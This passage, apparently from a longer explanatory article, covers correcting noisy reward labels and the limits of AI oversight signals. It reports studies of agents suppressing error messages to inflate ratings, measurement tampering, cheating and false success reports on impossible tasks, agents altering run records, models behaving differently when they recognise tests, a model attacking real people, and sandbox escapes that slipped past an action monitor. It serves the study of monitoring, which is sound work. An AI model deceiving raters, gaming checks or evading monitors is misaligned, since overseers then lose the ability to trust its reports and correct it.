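Pan and colleagues prove this for flip rates that are exactly right and add up to less than 1 for every example. As the sum approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and individual labels get enormous weights. Recovering the flip rates also requires assuming that each example is matched only with very similar ones, and that these include both good and bad responses. If the trusted set contains nothing like a certain kind of dangerous response, the program has to extrapolate the flip rates for that kind from other material.

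They tested CleanRM on three public data sets, keeping 5 per cent of the training labels as trusted and flipping some of the rest. The chance of a flip varied by example, based on another model's predictions. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the reward model does worse than always guessing the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
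|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best rival method (TrainRef) | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Letting the flip rates vary accounts for much of the gain. CleanRM had the lowest squared error on all three data sets, but several other methods had a lower average absolute error. None of these measures shows how often the reward model gives a harmful response a high score.

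The number of trusted labels mattered most when the noise was heavy. On UltraFeedback, adding trusted labels made a clear difference when 15 per cent of labels were wrong, but almost none when 5 per cent were. The benefit levelled off at about 60 per cent of the trusted set, or 3 per cent of the training data. With a fifth of the trusted set and 20 per cent of labels wrong, R² was still above 0.47. Even these small percentages can mean many labels, since 5 per cent of HelpSteer is up to about 1,850.

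The repaired reward models also produced safer language models. Pan and colleagues trained two language models with rewards learned from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on three sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On one set, HarmBench, Qwen3-8B's safety score was 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. CleanRM scored highest in all six comparisons.

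The researchers tested CleanRM on noise they created, and real mistakes may follow patterns that are harder to learn. Their trusted labels were the ones they had left unchanged. In UltraFeedback, those labels come from GPT-4, so a reward model repaired with them learns to match GPT-4's ratings, including the wrong ones. CleanRM also works only with labels on single responses, whereas many reward models learn from comparisons between two.

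## Why the remedies are weaker for oversight signals

The tank's inspector could check the pressure with a laboratory gauge at any time, and the visit did not affect the pressure. Checking an AI agent is harder. People may see only a log of its work, and they often have to study the agent in artificial tests. Its developers also keep retraining it, sometimes on the same signals that people use to judge it. Each of these conditions can undermine the corrections described so far.

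### Raters who see only part of the work

A validation subsample needs true labels for at least a few cases. But a software agent may run hundreds of commands, and the person rating it may see only a summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what an agent learns from such ratings.

In their model, G(s) is the true value of a sequence of states s. The rater sees only observations o, forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened, and judges by the average value under that belief:

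perceived value of o = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

The rater then chooses between recordings according to the Bradley–Terry model, applied to perceived values. Ordinary reward learning assumes that raters see everything, so it trains the agent to maximise perceived value.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install graphics software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 6, doing nothing 0, a failure with a visible error −1 and a failure with a suppressed error −3. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent suppressed an error and an 80 per cent chance that it did nothing.

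| Agent's behaviour | True value | Value as the rater perceives it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs, shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs, suppresses errors | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

With these values, training on the ratings teaches the agent to suppress errors whenever the rater's suspicion is below one in three. Lang and colleagues found such a switch in behavior in simulations with an artificial rater, exactly where their formula predicted it.

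Making the rater more suspicious does not always help. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long log that the rater would rather not read. Installing quietly is the best behaviour, but it never looks best, because doing nothing also leaves an empty log and carries no risk of an error message. In the simulations, the agent skipped the installation when the rater was trusting and produced the long log when the rater was sceptical.

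Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong, provided that a given state always produces the same observation. Let J be the average true value of an agent's behaviour, J_obs the average perceived value, E⁺ the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

When one agent is best only by its ratings (J_obs) and another is best only in true performance (J), raters must overestimate the first more than the second, underestimate it less, or both. The paper calls the greater overestimation deceptive inflation and the smaller underestimation overjustification. Neither requires intent to deceive. When outputs are simply good or bad, the overestimation error E⁺ is the share of all outputs that are bad but pass, which is the error a safety engineer most wants to avoid.

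A reward-learning program that tries to account for the rater's limited view may still not recover the true values, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparisons determine only the average value of the two cases, weighted by the rater's beliefs. If the rater thinks that one success in five involved suppression, a value of 6 for both cases fits the comparisons as well as 26 with suppression and 1 without. An agent trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors every time.

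In four simulated versions of the two examples, ordinary reward learning never found the best action, while a program that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. They prove that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values, provided the comparisons would determine those values if the beliefs were known exactly.

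A more direct remedy, suggested by Lang and colleagues, is to show some raters everything and mix these few expensive evaluations with many cheap ones. Developers can also design tasks whose outcome proves a violation, as Caldwell and colleagues did in their security tests.

Even a full record may leave something out. Many monitors examine the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, so they can't flag a plan that the model never wrote down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous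 best of about 6 minutes.

### Trusted labels from the easy cases

Sometimes people can establish the truth only in cases simple enough for them to understand. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets built around this problem. In measurement tampering, an AI system makes several measurements look good without achieving the result they are meant to measure.

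Each collection has a trusted set of easy cases, where every measurement matches the truth, and an untrusted set of harder cases, where some measurements are wrong. The learner receives the measurements for both sets but no true labels for the untrusted set. It must separate real successes from fake ones, in which all measurements are positive but the result did not occur.

In one dataset, short programs act on a virtual vault that starts with a diamond in it, and three measurements check whether the diamond is still there. The researchers wrote 29 kinds of action that cannot fool the measurements and 76 harder ones, and built the trusted cases from the 29 alone. Someone who looked only at the trusted cases would conclude that three positive measurements always mean the diamond is still there. In the untrusted training data, 40 per cent of cases are real successes and 10 per cent are fakes,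 in which all three measurements are positive but the diamond is gone. Three positive measurements are therefore wrong one time in five. The researchers chose these proportions, so they are not an estimate of how common tampering is.

Weighting the trusted cases doesn't solve this, because the harder cases had no chance of being selected. Roger and colleagues hoped to use the model's knowledge instead. A model that accurately predicts the measurements, including the faked ones, may contain information about whether the diamond is there, and further training might turn it into a detector of the real state. They scored detectors by AUROC, the machine-learning name for the c-statistic, which here is the chance that a real success scores higher than a fake one. In 2023, their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but did not reach the maximum performance.

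The researchers created that tampering by hand, but developers have since seen similar behaviour in real models. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. 凤凰网科技 also mentions OpenAI agents that tried to alter their own run records, although their written reasoning still showed what they were doing. Impossible tasks make false reports easy to identify, since any reported success must be false, but they provide little evidence about tasks that an agent could complete honestly and that people can't verify.

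### Tests that the model recognises

Developers need to find dangerous behaviour before release, so they take many of their checked cases from tests. This works if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96 per cent of episodes in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

This figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often the thought changed its behavior. If the model carries on as usual, the tests still represent its normal behavior. But if the thought affects what it does, the results are biased, like pressure readings at a plant where the crew lowers the pressure whenever the inspector visits. Running more tests then makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

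There is some evidence of such an effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57 to 53. The post calls its results very tentative, and even the version without the added line was a test, so none of these rates measures behaviour in ordinary use.

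A fall of that size would badly distort the estimates in the earlier monitoring example. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2 per cent of transcripts in use but only 0.4 per cent in tests, and the company uses the tests as its checked sample. Prediction-powered inference then gives about 0.5 per cent with its best weight, failing as it did with last month's labels. The sensitivity-specificity correction still gives 2 per cent, but only if the monitor is equally good at detecting violations in tests and in use. That is also doubtful, because OpenAI has found, according to 凤凰网科技, that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

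Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI agents in safety evaluations with agents facing similar decisions in real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. A company therefore cannot adjust its test results by a fixed factor.

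In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge using tools that examine the model's internal activity found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, if such an audit found violations in 1 per cent of transcripts, the rate without test awareness could be anything from 0 to 44 per cent.

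Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real situations as tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

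The best response to these problems is to check a random sample of real use. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use. A random sample also covers records nobody thought to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss them. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a security test, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. That scan had missed another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

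Random checks would not have found those four incidents either, because such incidents are too rare. If people read 1,000 random transcripts and find no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or about 1.4 million of the 481 million transcripts. A company therefore needs both random and targeted checks, as with the tank.

### Signals that fail together

Without true labels, correcting a noisy signal requires two signals whose errors are unrelated. AI judges with similar training may not meet this condition, because they can make the same mistakes.

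Bowkis and colleagues at AISI apply this point to whole safety assessments. They worry about a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next model is safe. The evidence would come from agents that share weights, training data and methods, and from human researchers who share biases. Treating these results as independent could make an assessment far too confident, even if every result were correct.

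For example, suppose a developer runs three tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests fail together once in 1,000 times. But if the tests share an assumption that is false 5 per cent of the time, and all three miss the danger whenever it is false, they fail together about 5 per cent of the time. That is about 50 times as often, even though each test still has a 10 per cent miss rate.

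Bowkis and colleagues also expect human review to catch a smaller share of the mistakes. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones that reviewers overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that people would never make and so do not look for. This is an argument about future systems, not a measurement. It also assumes that nobody can safely learn from failures, although the incidents of 2026 exposed some weaknesses without a catastrophe. But learning from such incidents would not help with a model whose first serious failure would be irreversible.

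The usual remedy is to combine signals that work differently, such as monitors of actions and written reasoning, a classifier that uses the model's internal activity, and human review. This should reduce shared error, but measuring the remainder requires many trusted labels. In the earlier example, 1,000 random transcripts contain about 20 violations, and the monitor catches 60 per cent of them. If a second monitor is equally sensitive, both will miss about 3.2 of the 20 if their errors are independent, and about 5.6 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. People would have to check several thousand transcripts to tell these cases apart reliably.

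Anthropic's wide search illustrates the difficulty. The company first scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, so the reviewer belonged to the same family of models as the agents it reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again, but four out of four is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 47 per cent, and similar searches had originally found those incidents. The result is therefore weak evidence about incidents that such searches tend to miss.

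### A perfect score for the wrong quantity

A signal can pass every accuracy check and still measure something other than what it was built to measure. A 2026 audit examined a probe that was supposed to detect, from a language model's internal activity, whether the model believed it was being monitored. The probe separated monitored from unmonitored cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When the auditor removed a single tag from the prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Removing random text of the same length barely changed it. The probe had learned to recognise the tag, so the AUROC of 1.00 was no evidence that it could detect a belief.

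A proxy that tracks the true state only under the conditions in which it was checked poses a different problem from noise. Suppose the tank operator mistook a clock for a pressure gauge, and the pressure rose at the same hour every day while the inspector was there. The clock would pass the inspection, and more checks on the same schedule would only increase the operator's trust in it. Regression calibration would convert the time into pressure precisely, but the estimates would be wrong once the plant changed its timetable.

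Finding such a fault requires varying the suspected cause while keeping everything else the same, as Mootz and colleagues did with their paired maze scenes. For a probe, this means changing the wording of the prompt while the condition of interest stays the same, then changing the condition while the wording stays the same. Researchers can also alter the internal activity that the probe uses and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. The audit included this test on another internal signal, already known to affect behaviour, and confirmed the effect, so its checks do not reject every signal. A probe that passes may still depend on a feature nobody thought to vary.

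### Errors that change with training

An oversight signal's errors depend partly on how the agent behaves, whereas a gauge's errors stay the same when the plant changes its output. In the installation example, the rater's belief that 20 per cent of empty logs hide a failure may have been accurate before training. Once the agent has learned to suppress error messages, every empty log hides a failure. Lang and colleagues show that perceived and true values would agree if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, but training makes the rater's knowledge out of date.

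The monitor's corrected violation rate can go wrong in the same way. Suppose training leaves the true rate at 2 per cent but makes violations harder to recognise, so that the monitor's sensitivity falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The flag rate drops from 3.16 to 2.56 per cent, and the correction, which still assumes a sensitivity of 0.6, gives a violation rate of 0.97 per cent. The company would believe that training had halved the number of violations, and it could not detect the error from the flags alone.

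Keeping a second signal out of training is a sensible precaution, but in experiments in 2026, training on one signal sometimes degraded another that was not used in training.

A monitor can also become less effective when developers replace one model with the next. AISI told models to try to escape weak simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what a program can do) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. These figures exclude the 64 per cent of episodes in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and they reflect the models' skill as well as the monitor's misses. The monitor still caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. In the technical report on this research, *Evidence & Trends in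 AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

Developers therefore need to label a new random sample of the agent's work after each round of training. In the example above, 1,000 such labels would give a violation rate of about 2 per cent with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, which is enough to cast doubt on the apparent improvement. The company should keep these labels out of later training. If it uses them to repair a reward model, it needs new labels to check the result.

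Fresh labels also let developers reset a monitor's alarm threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method related to the pouring robot's conformal threshold. The monitor raises the alarm the first time a safety score falls below a threshold set on labelled conversations. For example, a threshold that misses no more than four of 99 labelled unsafe conversations limits the false-safe rate to 5 per cent. This limit holds on average over the possible sets of labelled conversations, and a stricter version holds with a chosen level of confidence.

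A monitor can keep one kind of error within a limit and still not be useful. Schirmer and colleagues mainly limited false alarms, and their monitors met the target error rates on both maths answers and harmful conversations. But the share of harmful conversations the monitors caught depended on the score they used. They caught close to 100 per cent on one data set, using a classifier trained for that task, and below 80 per cent on another, using a general-purpose safety classifier. A developer who reports a limit on false alarms should therefore also report the false-safe rate.

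Both limits require the labelled transcripts to come from the same source as the ones the monitor will see, so they no longer hold when training changes the agent. If 2 per cent of transcripts contain violations, people have to read about 4,950 random transcripts to find 99 that do, and do so again after every round of training.
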